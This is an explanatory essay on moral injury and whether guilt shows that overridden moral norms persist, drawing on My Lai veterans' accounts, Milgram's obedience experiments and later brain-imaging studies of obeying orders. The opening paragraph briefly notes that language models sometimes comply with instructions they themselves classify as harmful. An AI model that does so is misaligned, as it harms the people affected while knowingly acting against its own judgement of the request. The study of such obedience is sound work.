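# Moral injury and lasting guilt as evidence that overridden norms persist

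## What it means for a norm to be overridden but not lost

People sometimes do what they believe is wrong because an officer orders it or because everyone around them is doing it. Some of them suffer for it, during the act or for decades afterwards. Clinicians use the term moral injury for lasting harm to a person's feelings, beliefs and conduct after a serious breach of their moral beliefs, by themselves or by others. Psychologists and philosophers are also interested in such suffering as evidence of what the person believed. A soldier who feels guilty about an order he carried out seems to still hold the rule he broke. Whether that inference is sound matters for understanding obedience and mass killing. The question has also come up recently for language models, which sometimes comply with an instruction that they also classify as harmful.

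Varnado Simpson was a nineteen-year-old American rifleman when his unit, Charlie Company, killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam in March 1968. According to the account in Our Weekly's *A Veterans Day look-back at the My Lai Massacre* (2012), he did not want to shoot a woman who was running along a tree line, but he had orders and he fired. Then he saw that she had been carrying a baby. In an earlier telling, he first told his platoon leader to shoot her himself, and the platoon leader replied with a direct order. Simpson went on to kill and mutilate others, between 20 and 25 people by his own count. Years later he wrote in his diary that he could not forgive himself, even if he had acted on orders. He attempted suicide three times, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that he eventually killed himself.

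Harry Stanley, another man in the company, refused an order to shoot and dared his lieutenant, William Calley, to court-martial him. Kenneth Hodges, a sergeant who had trained the company, later told an interviewer, "We did not violate any moral standards." Stanley acted on his norm against the killing, while Simpson acted against his but seems to have kept something of it. Hodges gave no sign that such a norm had figured in his thinking at all.

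### Norms, override and erosion

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as the rules that mark out what is appropriate, required or forbidden in a group. Once a person adopts a norm, they use it to guide and evaluate behaviour. A norm is internalised when a person accepts it as their own and applies it even when no one is watching. People seem to have such norms, since participants routinely cooperate in anonymous cooperation games that they know they will play only once.

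A norm is overridden when a person has internalised it and it applies, but something else determines what they do, such as fear, the example of the group, or a second norm. Hodges said that disobeying an order never crossed his mind, as one would expect of someone who had thoroughly internalised a norm of obedience. A norm persists if it survives the override. This is possible because a person can fail to follow a rule and still judge their actions by it. When a norm erodes, it weakens or changes, so the act no longer seems wrong to the person.

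Rationalisation means explaining one's act so that it looks permitted or excusable, to oneself or to others. It is hard to classify as a sign that a norm has been overridden or that it has been lost, because a person may need the excuse while the norm still troubles him, and may also repeat it until he no longer holds the norm.

Signs that a norm persists can appear before, during or after the act. A standing judgement is the agent's continuing view that the act is wrong, whether or not this affects conduct. A pull to stop is conflict, hesitation or distress that pushes the agent towards stopping during the act. In the best-known case, many of Stanley Milgram's participants trembled and protested while giving what they believed were electric shocks. An after-effect is guilt, repair or changed conduct that follows from the norm once the act is over.

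These signs do not always occur together. The philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. According to Jonathan Birch's abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Gibbard thought that acceptance depends on language and is uniquely human, but that a dog can also be in the grip of a norm. A standing judgement is close to acceptance, and a pull to stop is close to grip. Someone may therefore call an act wrong and feel nothing while doing it, or recoil from an act that he sincerely calls permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for both cases, since it says that parts of norm psychology may run automatically and oppose conscious decisions, and that the norms people avow need not be the ones they have internalised. It also cites research suggesting that breaking an internalised norm, such as the one against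 breaking promises, may take self-control, though the details remain unclear. If that is right, a pull to stop should produce signs of effort even in someone who obeys smoothly.

Simpson's responses that morning do not all fit one category. His reluctance before the first shot looks like a pull to stop. He recalled that after he saw the baby, he went blank and just started killing, and he describes nothing like hesitation in those later killings. The diary, written long afterwards, contains both a standing judgement and an after-effect.

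### Guilt, shame and remorse

In 1971 the psychologist Helen Block Lewis drew the now standard distinction between guilt and shame. Clark's review of *Shame and Guilt* quotes the passage, in which shame is directly about the self and guilt focuses on the thing done. June Price Tangney and others did much research on this distinction. *When style meets strategy* sums it up as the difference between thinking "I am a bad person" and thinking "I did something bad". On this account, people feel both emotions when they measure themselves against norms they have internalised.

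Guilt is a painful feeling about a particular act for which one holds oneself responsible, while shame is about the whole self. Remorse is guilt together with a wish that one had acted otherwise and, usually, a wish to repair the harm. One offender interviewed for *I'm Not That Person*, a study of moral injury in forensic psychiatric patients, expressed something close to remorse: "I still feel guilty about it… I wish it never happened."

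Guilt is more informative than shame about whether a norm persists, because guilt concerns an act, and an act can be matched to a rule. A soldier might feel shame because he looked weak or because the newspapers printed his name. In practice the two are hard to distinguish. *I'm Not That Person* began with shame, guilt and regret as separate themes but gave up separating them because they overlapped too much. *The Moralizing Effect* reports that laypeople do not use the words "shame" and "guilt" consistently either. Simpson wrote that he felt ashamed of what he did and that part of him was evil, which by the textbook definition is shame with guilt mixed in. A witness's choice of word is therefore weak evidence, and one has to ask what the feeling is about.

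Psychologists also disagree about how guilt differs from shame. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* ties guilt to seeing oneself as able and willing to do harm, and shame to seeing oneself as unable to live up to an ideal. On that view, guilt leads either to repair or to self-punishment. Self-punishment is easy to miss if one looks only for apologies. When a stray bullet killed his young son, Simpson told himself that the death was his punishment for My Lai.

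### The inference

Spelled out, the reasoning from suffering to a surviving norm has four premises and a conclusion:

1. He suffers over the act.
2. The suffering is guilt.
3. Guilt requires a norm that he accepts.
4. He accepted that norm when he acted.
5. So the norm persisted through the override.

The first three premises show only that he accepts the norm now. Any conclusion about the moment of the act depends on premise 4, which guilt felt years later does not establish.

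The definition of guilt also creates a trade-off between premises 2 and 3. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* reports the view of Tangney and her co-author Ronda Dearing that in guilt we feel bad about having done something wrong, broken a norm or harmed somebody. Harming somebody need not involve breaking any norm. Vaish (2018), who studies guilt in young children, also describes it without mentioning a rule, as sympathy for a victim combined with awareness of having caused the harm. If guilt is this broad, it is easy to show that a veteran feels it, but premise 3 is false. The inference needs a narrower sense, in which guilt includes a judgement that one broke one's own standard. Premise 3 is then true almost by definition, but premise 2 is harder to establish, because it requires showing that the veteran feels guilt in this sense and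 not some other pain.

### Rival explanations and the tests that separate them

The soldier may have acquired the norm, or regained it, after the act. He might go home to a country horrified by the massacre, have children, and come to see the villagers in a way he did not at the time. His guilt would be genuine, but premise 4 would still be false. John Smail, another Charlie Company veteran, said in a documentary whose transcript PBS Wisconsin carries, "It hurts me now more than it did then". He explained that at the time you are thinking about living. His remark is consistent both with a norm he still held but could not attend to in danger and with one that had lapsed and later returned.

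Signs that date from the act or before it count for more than later ones. The source of the evidence also matters. In *The Scene of the Crime*, Hersh (2015) recalls that Paul Meadlo, one of the main shooters, told him, "At the time it didn't bother me." But soldiers who had been there testified that Meadlo had been playing with the children and handing out candy, looked at Calley in disbelief when the order came, and began to cry after he opened fire. If investigators had relied on Meadlo's memory, they would have recorded no pull to stop. Memory can also err in the other direction, and a man who needs to think well of himself has a motive to recall reluctance. Simpson's story of his objection comes only from Simpson, whose count of the people he killed rose from about ten in 1969 to more than twenty later.

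Fear of punishment or blame can also be mistaken for guilt. Hersh writes that Meadlo stepped on a mine the morning after the massacre and, while waiting for the helicopter, shouted at Calley that God would punish him for what he had made Meadlo do. His outburst mixed moral judgement, dread and the shifting of blame. Charles Hutto's case is clearer because a military court had tried and acquitted him over My Lai. Fifteen years after the massacre, the Texas Observer (1983) described him as full of pain and grief and unable to forget. He cannot have feared prison by then, though he might have feared his neighbours' opinion.

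Privacy offers a more general test, because an internalised norm should operate when nobody can find out. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant experiment. According to Molho's briefing on the study, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, 7,978 people chose between a selfish and a generous division of real money with a stranger. In one condition they could avoid learning how their choice would affect the other person, although finding out was free. In another they had the full facts and chose in private. In a third they had the full facts and knew their choice would appear online, where all participants could see it.

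People chose generously more often when they could not avoid the facts, especially if they were prone to guilt. Letting strangers see their choices made almost no difference. Private standards therefore influence ordinary decisions. However, the experiment measured choices, not feelings after a wrong. It also left out the audience a veteran is likely to care about, the people who know him.

Horror could also explain the lasting distress. Blood and mortal danger distress people whatever they believe about right and wrong, and *The Moralizing Effect* notes that excessive guilt is a listed symptom of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. One test is whether the distress depends on what the norm forbids. If a man is troubled by a norm against killing civilians, he should suffer more over a bloodless killing of a prisoner than over a gory death in a firefight. If he is troubled by gore,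 he should suffer more over the firefight. Simpson's evidence supports both explanations. He balked at shooting a woman before there was anything gruesome to see, but the image he returned to was the baby's ruined face.

It is harder to rule out sorrow at having caused harm without breaking any norm, one form of which philosophers call agent-regret. Simpson thought the woman might be carrying a weapon and did not know about the baby, so part of his pain over that death could be this kind of sorrow. He could not say the same of the killings that followed.

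Willingness to make sacrifices to repair harm is weaker evidence of guilt than one might hope. Vaish points out that children as young as two try to mend what they have broken, and that they might do so out of sympathy alone, or merely because they recognise that they caused the damage. If repair requires sacrifice and wins no credit, that does count against fear of blame as the motive. To distinguish guilt from sorrow, one needs to know whether the person thinks he should have acted otherwise and whether he will admit what he did. Kenneth Schiel, a Charlie Company veteran who returned to My Lai, apologised repeatedly to Pham Thanh Cong, a survivor who directs the museum there, but would not say whether he had shot villagers. Cong turned down his request to join the anniversary ceremony and told Hersh that he had no interest in easing the pain of a man who would not own up.

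Later conduct is a further test, since a norm that survived should guide conduct again once the pressure lifts. *Two Faces of Shame*, a study of 476 jail inmates, found that those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year after release. Proneness to shame did not predict less reoffending, and it was associated with blaming others, which predicted more. In *Guilt in Young Children*, Kochanska, Gross and colleagues (2002) led 106 small children to believe that they had damaged valuable objects. They report that the children who displayed more guilt were less likely to break rules at 56 months, but that a fearful temperament had contributed to the guilt. Finding fear therefore does not rule out guilt, or the reverse. Both studies measured a general tendency to feel guilty, which is weaker evidence than a change in conduct after one particular act.

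The last rival explanation is selection bias. Reporters and clinicians tend to meet the men who suffer, because those men seek treatment or have a painful story to tell. Another Charlie Company veteran, in the documentary carried by PBS Wisconsin, said "I have no shame" and that the shame belonged to the politicians and the military. Selection bias doesn't weaken the evidence that an overridden norm persists in any one sufferer, but it distorts any estimate of how often such norms persist.

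### How far guilt should move the estimate

An example with invented figures shows how strongly guilt can support the claim that a norm persists. Suppose 200 soldiers carry out the same wrongful order, and the norm persists in 100 of them. Guilt appears in 40% of those 100 and, for other reasons, in 10% of the rest. Of the 50 soldiers who feel guilt, 40 have kept the norm, so learning that a soldier feels guilt raises the probability of persistence from 50% to 80%.

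Of the 150 who show no guilt, 60 kept the norm, so its absence lowers the probability only to 40%. The same results follow from multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the two rates:

- guilt present: 1:1 × (0.40 ÷ 0.10) = 4:1, or 80%
- guilt absent: 1:1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.90) = 2:3, or 40%

The evidence is lopsided because of the assumption that most soldiers whose norm persists show no guilt, perhaps because they rationalise or keep quiet. A veteran's calm is therefore weak evidence that the norm has eroded. Hodges gave stronger evidence than calm when he said outright that the killing was moral.

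The 80% depends heavily on the 10% rate of apparent guilt in the second group. If an observer counts any suffering as guilt, including horror and fear, and 30 men in that group now qualify, the probability falls to 40 in 70, or about 57%. The tests of timing, content, privacy, repair and later conduct are useful so far as they keep that rate low, but they don't correct for selection. A reporter who interviews only the 50 apparently guilty men will miss the 60 who kept the norm but show no guilt. The reporter will also find that four in five interviewees kept the norm and may suppose the same of the whole unit, where the true share is half.

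## Milgram's participants: distress while obeying

The My Lai veterans mostly described their feelings long after the killing, when memory and the need for excuses could have changed their accounts. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, by contrast, recorded people's reactions as they happened in his experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. Observers watched through one-way mirrors, usually with a tape recorder running, while ordinary people did something that many of them seemed to think was wrong. Other researchers have since repeated the procedure in several countries and adapted it for language models. Milgram's experiments remain the best-known evidence on whether obedient people feel a pull to stop.

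### The procedure and the recorded distress

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the baseline version. Forty men from the New Haven area, aged 20 to 50, came to the laboratory for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher". The "learner" was a mild-mannered accountant who worked for Milgram. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher then tested him on word pairs and was told to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts.

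The learner received no shocks and followed a script. In this version the teacher heard nothing from him until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter replied with up to four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. A class of Yale psychology students had predicted that about 1% of people would go to the end.

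The participants' distress surprised Milgram. They sweated, trembled, stuttered, bit their lips, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 laughed or smiled nervously, and three had uncontrollable fits of laughter. One of the three, a 46-year-old encyclopedia salesman, had such a violent fit that the staff had to stop the session. A businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered, "Oh God, let's stop it", but then obeyed to the end. Other men stayed calm throughout.

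Milgram was inconsistent about how common the extreme reactions were. His 1963 paper describes sweating and trembling as characteristic of the experiment, but its abstract and his later book attribute extreme tension only to some participants. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 14 men who laughed nervously obeyed, so that figure can't be used as a rate of distress among obedient participants.

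In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reports that participants rated how tense they had been at their worst moment on a 14-point scale. The answers covered the whole scale, with most in the middle and upper parts. Obedient participants rated themselves slightly more tense than defiant ones. Milgram thought such ratings were only a rough indication. The small difference may only reflect that obedient participants stayed longer and pressed higher-voltage switches.

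Even so, the tension ratings didn't distinguish those who stopped from those who went on. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, politely refused to continue after 210 volts and said afterwards that she had not been tense at all. Elinor Rosenblum, who did volunteer work with school dropouts, kept muttering "I'm shaking" and went to 450 volts. A pull to stop is most visible in people who feel it and carry on. Brandt acted on her norm, so she had little inner conflict to show.

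### Milgram's theory of strain

Milgram explained the distress by supposing that people can function in two ways. A person acting on his own checks his impulses against his conscience. When he enters a hierarchy and accepts another person's right to direct him, he comes to see himself as an agent of that person's wishes. Milgram called this the agentic state. A person in this state feels responsible to the authority but not for what the authority tells him to do. He still has moral feelings, but they are now about how well he does the job.

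Milgram reasoned that if a man's shift into obedience were complete, he would accept the authority's account of what he was doing and feel no tension. Tension therefore shows that the shift is only partial, because some of the person's own values remain outside the authority's control and clash with the orders. Milgram compared the state he produced in the laboratory to a light doze that a loud noise can interrupt, and the state that Hitler's or Stalin's government produced to deep sleep.

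He called the resulting discomfort strain. "Binding factors" hold the participant in place against it. He has promised to help, and to stop he would have to tell the experimenter to his face that he is wrong. He has also gone up the board one small step at a time, so stopping now means admitting that he should not have given the earlier shocks. Milgram summarised the outcome in two inequalities:

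- obedience: B > s − r
- disobedience: B < s − r

Here B is the strength of the binding factors, s is the strain, and r is the strain the participant relieves by other means. If B is 10 and s is 12, the participant will stop unless he can relieve some of the strain. Reducing it by 3 is enough for him to carry on.

Milgram described many ways of reducing strain without disobeying. Some participants used avoidance, turning their heads away or reading the word pairs loudly enough to drown out the protests. Others used denial, rejecting the evidence that the learner was in pain, although obedient participants more often denied responsibility than pain. Some tapped the switch for about a twentieth of a second instead of the usual half-second, and later said they had asserted their humanity by doing so. Others stressed the correct answer as they read it out. Rosenblum both tapped the switch briefly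 and stressed the correct answers, and told the learner afterwards she had hoped he would hear the hint.

Verbal dissent could be a step towards refusal, but Milgram thought it could also let people relieve their tension and continue. Fred Prozi, an unemployed man of about fifty, told the experimenter, "I'm not going to kill that man in there." He asked repeatedly for someone to check on the learner. At 375 volts he asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter replied, "The responsibility is mine", and Prozi went on to 450 volts.

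The theory has a weakness as an explanation because Milgram had no independent way to measure B, s or r, so one can choose values after the event to fit any outcome. He also treated trembling as both a sign of strain and a way of relieving it, so a participant who stops trembling might have lost his objection or found some other relief.

A participant who protests while obeying expresses a judgement he still holds, but protesting may also make it easier for him to continue. Prozi's objections are therefore good evidence that he still thought the shocks were wrong, but not that he was about to stop.

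### Which norm the tension came from

The participants' tension is evidence that the norm against hurting people persisted only if that norm caused the tension. Milgram listed five sources of strain, and three have little to do with the norm. Screams are unpleasant to hear, like chalk squeaking on glass. Some participants feared that the learner would retaliate or sue. The experimenter and the learner were also giving contradictory orders, which Milgram said would cause strain even in a person with no values of his own. The other two sources are closer to a moral norm. The participant was violating his values, and his behavior clashed with his picture of himself.

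In a different chapter of the book, Milgram attributes the trembling and anxious laughter to the prospect of defying authority. He argues that people have internalised a rule of respect for authority and feel anxious when they consider breaking it. On this reading, the trembling is evidence of a norm of obedience, and the anxiety helps keep the participant in his chair. Both explanations could be true of the same person, and an observer who sees only the trembling cannot tell them apart.

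Participants' own accounts are slight evidence that their distress was guilt rather than sympathy alone. Morris Braverman, a social worker who had struggled to stifle his laughter, said he was most tense when the learner first cried out and he realised he was hurting him. Rosenblum said she had been nervous because she was hurting the man. Milgram found her answer self-centred because she seemed more upset by her own part in the learner's pain than by the pain itself, but guilt has that same focus. Someone who holds a norm against hurting people should mind doing it herself, whereas sympathy alone would make her equally upset whoever pressed the switch.

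Better evidence comes from what other participants did when Milgram changed the orders:

- In one variation, 40 participants chose the shock levels themselves. The average was 3.6 on the 30-step scale, about 54 volts, and 38 of them never went beyond the point at which the learner first protested vehemently.
- In another, an apparent fellow participant proposed raising the shocks step by step. Sixteen of 20 refused to follow him to the end. When he took over the switches, almost all of the 16 protested and five physically intervened.
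- When two other "teachers", both working for Milgram, refused to go on, 36 of 40 participants also broke off. Without those examples, 14 of 40 had done so.
- When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, obedience fell sharply. Some participants gave lower shocks than they reported to him.

These participants' behaviour shows that most people drawn from the same population applied something like the norm when nobody in authority was pressing them. That makes it much more likely that the obedient participants held the norm when they acted, though it can't prove that Prozi or Rosenblum did, since these were different people. The telephone variation is the strongest evidence, because those participants deceived the experimenter to spare the learner and had nothing to gain by it.

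The evidence from the group variation is less clear. One participant said he had already been thinking about quitting when the first of the other two men refused. Another said he had stopped so as not to seem callous and cruel to them. The first participant seems to have had a norm against continuing but needed someone else to refuse before he acted on it, while the second might have been protecting his reputation.

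Distance also affected obedience. More people refused when the learner sat in the same room, and still more when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. Milgram concluded that moral judgement could not fully explain the refusals, because shocking a helpless man is just as wrong from the next room. Some of the urge to stop was probably a direct reaction to visible suffering. But closeness might also have strengthened the norm's influence, since a man holding down someone's arm will find it hard to think of himself as just reading out word pairs.

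### Whether participants believed in the shocks

A participant who was sure the shocks were fake had no reason to apply a norm against hurting people, so obeying did not override it. Gina Perry, an Australian writer and researcher, and three colleagues examined this possibility in 2019 by reanalysing a comparison that Milgram's team had made but never published. In 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than the others. If belief made no difference and each variation was equally likely to go either way, 18 or more would show this pattern about once in 190 tries. In PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims*, Perry argues that obedience was not automatic and depended on "commonsense judgements" by people who were convinced to different degrees.

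This means that some of the obedient participants were probably not overriding any norm, and that people who thought the pain was real tended to stop sooner, as one would expect if they objected to causing it. But many believers still obeyed fully. In a condition where the teacher could hear the learner's complaints, Milgram found that 58% of those who accepted the deception had obeyed fully, as had 60% of those in the most convinced category. David Rosenhan repeated the experiment with more probing interviews and had independent judges assess belief. They found that 60% of his participants had accepted the situation completely, and 85% of that group had obeyed to the end.

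Milgram changed his account of whether participants believed the shocks were real. In 1963 he wrote that no participant had suspected the shock generator was fake. By 1974 he estimated that between two and four people in each condition had not thought they were giving painful shocks. On a questionnaire sent about a year after the sessions, a fifth of participants reported serious doubts. He kept the doubters in his data because he thought their disbelief might be a result of obeying rather than its cause.

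Straight after her session, for example, Rosenblum said that the shocks had been extremely painful and that every time she pressed the button, "I died." Months later she wrote that her "mature and well-educated brain" had not believed in them. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have counted her as a disbeliever. Participants reported their beliefs only after they had acted, and those who had given the highest shocks had the most to excuse. Rationalisation could therefore have produced some or all of the pattern that Perry and her colleagues found.

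Participants interviewed immediately after the sessions had less time to revise their stories. PsyPost describes research on 91 recordings of these interviews, in which most obedient participants justified continuing by saying the learner was not really being harmed. They may have suspected a trick, or they may have believed the pain was real but trusted the experimenter's assurance that the shocks caused no permanent damage. Jack Washington, a drill-press operator, thought the shocks were extremely painful but accepted that they did no lasting injury. He went to 450 volts, looking sad and dejected throughout. Rosenblum said she had feared the learner was in shock and added, "But I knew you wouldn't let anything happen to him."

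With this kind of trust, the participant did not believe he was maiming anyone. He still believed he was causing severe pain to a man who was demanding to be let out, and a norm against that would still apply.

In reply to the disbelief critique, *True believers* (Doris, Niemi and Machery, 2024) argues that general disbelief cannot easily explain how participants behaved in these experiments and their many replications, and that it fits badly with what participants said about the experience. The distress is especially hard for the critics to explain, because someone who is certain of a hoax has little reason to tremble or plead. Participants with partial doubts could still feel a strong pull to stop, since even a one-in-four chance of electrocuting a man is ample reason for distress. The critique is most damaging for the obedient participants who stayed calm, and gives much less reason to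 doubt the inner conflict of those who shook and begged the experimenter to check on the learner.

### Commitment to the science

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject Milgram's view that obedient people hand their will over to an authority. They argue that obedient participants identified with the experimenter and the science he represented, and willingly worked for its success, which they call engaged followership. *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026) describes the theory as portraying obedient participants as committed and free of tension, because a participant sides with either the experimenter or the learner. If that is right, participants who obeyed felt no pull to stop.

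Milgram's data do not fit this. Obedient participants reported at least as much tension as defiant ones, and the businessman who muttered "let's stop it" was troubled. A more modest version, in which commitment to science overrode the norm, fits several participants well. A year after his session, Braverman wrote that he had clung to the value of a memory experiment at the expense of another value, "don't hurt someone else who is helpless". He identified with the science but also felt the conflict, so his commitment explains why he overrode the norm and gives no reason to think he lacked it.

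The stronger version does fit some people. Bruno Batta, a welder, kept a blank face as he forced the screaming learner's hand onto the plate. He was deferential to the experimenter and at the end apologised to the experimenter that "it couldn't have been a full experiment", so any regret he showed was about the research. Pasqual Gino, a water inspector, was alone with the learner and telephoned the experimenter three times. He later explained that "Yale knows what's going on", and that if Yale thought it was all right, so did he.

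The wider evidence for the theory is mixed. Haslam, Reicher and their colleagues found that stronger identification with the experimenter was associated with higher shocks across versions of Milgram's procedure. Le and Caspar point out that the samples used by Haslam and Reicher's group were largely academic social psychologists and first-year psychology students or, in another study, professional actors. Several later studies with more varied participants did not find the link. In Le and Caspar's experiment, participants received orders to give another volunteer real but mildly painful shocks. Those who identified more with the experimenter refused about as often as the rest, and a brain measure of conflict did not differ between the groups.

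Mild shocks differ too much from an apparent 450 volts for this result to show what motivated Milgram's participants. Le and Caspar also cite Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz's analysis of Milgram's post-session interviews, which suggests that identification alone can't explain the variety of reasons participants had for obeying.

### Broken rules on the tapes

David Kaposi and David Sumeghy have also questioned whether the obedient participants were doing the memory experiment at all. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports on their study of 136 recorded sessions from four conditions. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. No fully obedient participant did all of this every time. On average, these participants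 broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, though they always pressed the switch. Defiant participants broke it in 30.6% of the sequences they completed before refusing.

The most frequent violation among obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, which almost guaranteed that he would get it wrong. Violations increased as the learner's protests grew louder, and stayed frequent after he fell silent. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific setting had collapsed. The experimenter rarely corrected anyone, and they suggest that the experimenter's silence was a kind of coercive control that left participants less free to choose than the phrase "willing obedience" implies.

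Some of these violations look like signs that participants felt an urge to stop. Milgram had already listed reading over the protests as a form of avoidance, and a person who was trying not to hear the screams would break the rules more often as the screams got louder. Avoidance less easily explains why the violations continued after the screams ended. By then participants may have been hurrying to finish, as Prozi was when he raced through the last word pairs. They may also have been forgetful, or have stopped taking the exercise seriously because they thought it was a sham. Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that they cannot determine motives from the tapes.

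The two averages also don't show that obedient participants were in worse turmoil than defiant ones at the same stage. They cover different stretches of the session, since defiant participants left before the long final phase in which violations were common. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone breaks the rules in 20% of the first ten sequences and 60% of the later ones. A participant who completes 30 sequences will break the rules in 14, or 47%, while one who stops after 15 will do so in 5, or 33%. This gap is close to the one Kaposi and Sumeghy found, even though the two participants behaved identically until one of them quit.

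The audio study provides little evidence for or against a pull to stop. It counts more against engaged followership, because a participant who cared about the memory research would have wanted the learner to hear the questions.

### After the session

Milgram did not expect obedient participants to feel guilty. He wrote that people experience actions done under command as "virtually guiltless" because they do not see the actions as their own. He thought disobedient participants were the ones who suffered afterwards, from a gnawing sense that they had let the experimenter down. The norm they had overridden would be the norm of obedience.

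His own cases do not all fit that prediction. Jan Rensaleer, an industrial engineer, refused to go on at 255 volts and was troubled that he had gone so far. He said that he should have stopped at the learner's first complaint, and he took full responsibility. Rosenblum, who had obeyed to the end, begged the learner to forgive her when the staff brought him in. By then she knew that he was an actor and had received no shocks.

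Others showed no such after-effect. Batta reported on the follow-up questionnaire that he had fully believed in the shocks and that the experiment had not bothered him at all. In a group discussion months later, Gino said that he had believed the learner was dead until the door opened, and that when his wife asked what if the man had died, he answered, "So he's dead. I did my job!" Gino's answer, like Hodges's remark about My Lai, shows more than calm and comes close to a judgement that he had done right.

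The aggregate figures come from Milgram's efforts to find out whether he had harmed anyone. In 1964 the psychologist Diana Baumrind had criticised him for subjecting people to such stress and loss of dignity. According to Macmillan's introductory psychology textbook, 84% of participants said on the follow-up questionnaire that they were glad to have taken part, and only about 1% regretted it. A psychiatrist who examined participants found no signs of long-term harm, according to a handout from the course provider Alison.

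These results are reassuring about injury, but they are a very poor measure of guilt. A person can be glad he took part in an experiment and still feel guilty about what he did in it. Braverman thought he had learned something of personal importance, but it appalled him. He wrote that he had not known he was capable of such obedience, and quoted his wife's remark, "You can call yourself Eichmann." A psychiatrist may also find no disorder in someone who feels ordinary, proportionate guilt.

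According to another Macmillan textbook, Perry and other scholars who studied Milgram's archives later found that participants had been more distressed and less thoroughly debriefed than he had suggested. Perry also traced former participants decades afterwards, and some of them were still troubled by what they had done. This evidence has the same problems of memory and selection as the evidence from the My Lai veterans. Some of the participants' guilt or shame may also have come from living with the reputation of a famous experiment that the public associated with Nazi war criminals.

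Debriefing complicates all these reports. Milgram says the staff told every participant, at the very least, that the learner had not received dangerous shocks. They also arranged a friendly meeting with him and assured obedient participants that their behaviour was entirely normal. Learning that the shocks were not dangerous removed the reason to feel sorry for the learner, and being told their behaviour was normal gave obedient participants an excuse. Most participants might therefore have reported little guilt even if the norm had survived intact.

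For the same reason, guilt that remained after a full debriefing is unusually good evidence that an overridden norm persists. A veteran's pain may be grief for the people he killed, but Rosenblum and Braverman had no victim to grieve for, so what still troubled them must have been what they had been willing to do. Braverman seems to describe shame more than guilt, since he was appalled by what he had found himself capable of, but he also named the rule he had broken.

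None of this applies to participants who went home only partly informed. A participant who was still unsure whether he had injured the learner might simply have been worried about the man's health or afraid of the police. Before treating his painful memory as a sign that the norm survived, we would need to know what the staff had told him and when.

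## Following orders in the laboratory: what brain measurements show

Milgram recorded visible distress in his participants, but he could not tell how strongly they were reacting to the learner's pain. A man who trembled might still have reacted less to it than if he had chosen to give the shocks himself. Since 2016 the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have tried to measure whether people react less to pain they cause under orders than to pain they choose to cause. The difference matters for whether an overridden norm persists, because a norm against hurting people can make a person feel a pull to stop only if he registers that he is hurting someone.

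### Real shocks for small sums

*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic design. Two women who do not know each other sit face to face, one as the "agent" and the other as the "victim", and swap roles halfway through. The agent has two keys. One gives the victim a real, mildly painful shock and earns the agent 5p, while the other does neither. In the free-choice condition, the experimenter looks away and the agent decides for herself on each of 60 trials. In the other condition, the experimenter stands beside her and tells her each time whether to give a shock. The researchers call this coercion, though Le and Caspar make clear that it involves no threat.

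The design removes the main doubt about Milgram's results, since every agent has felt the shock and can see the victim's hand twitch. It also removes most of the moral pressure, and nobody withdrew from the 2016 experiments or reported any distress. In the first experiment, agents free to choose gave an average of 31 shocks in 60 trials, about as many as the 30 the experimenter ordered. In the second they freely gave only about 19, so there the orders did lead them to hurt their partners more often. Some agents were also retaliating, since those who had received many shocks as victims tended to give many as agents.

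### The sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. People who have done harm have a motive to deny feeling in control, so the researchers measured the sense of agency indirectly, through time perception. The delay between a movement and its effect seems shorter when the movement is voluntary. In the experiment, each key press produced a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and the agent estimated the delay. A longer estimate indicates a weaker sense of agency.

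The first experiment analysed 39 women who could take money from their partner and 19 who could give shocks. Their time estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 under orders. A second experiment with 20 women, all giving shocks, found a similar gap. Their estimates under orders were no different from those they gave when the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key. They also rated how responsible they had felt from 0 to 100, averaging 87 for free choices, 35 under orders and 18 when the experimenter moved their finger.

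Caspar and colleagues conclude that people who say they were "only obeying orders" may be describing a real difference in what they experienced as they acted, not just making an excuse afterward. That supports part of Milgram's account of obedience, although a rating of 35 means the women still felt some responsibility.

However, the time estimates are weak evidence about the norm against causing pain, because they lengthened just as much when the experimenter ordered the agent to spare the victim. Le and Caspar note that a smaller version of the effect appears in tasks with no moral content. The measure seems to reflect being told what to do, whatever the instruction. In the first experiment, the free choices always came before the orders, so tiredness or boredom could also explain some of the gap.

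### The response to the victim's pain

Caspar and three colleagues then moved the task into an MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a proxy for brain activity. They published the results as *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020). Ellwood (2021) reports in *Brain imaging study reveals blunted empathic response to others’ pain* that 40 people took part and that agents watched the victim's hand on live video. Agents gave an average of 23 shocks in 60 free trials, and the experimenter ordered shocks on half the trials.

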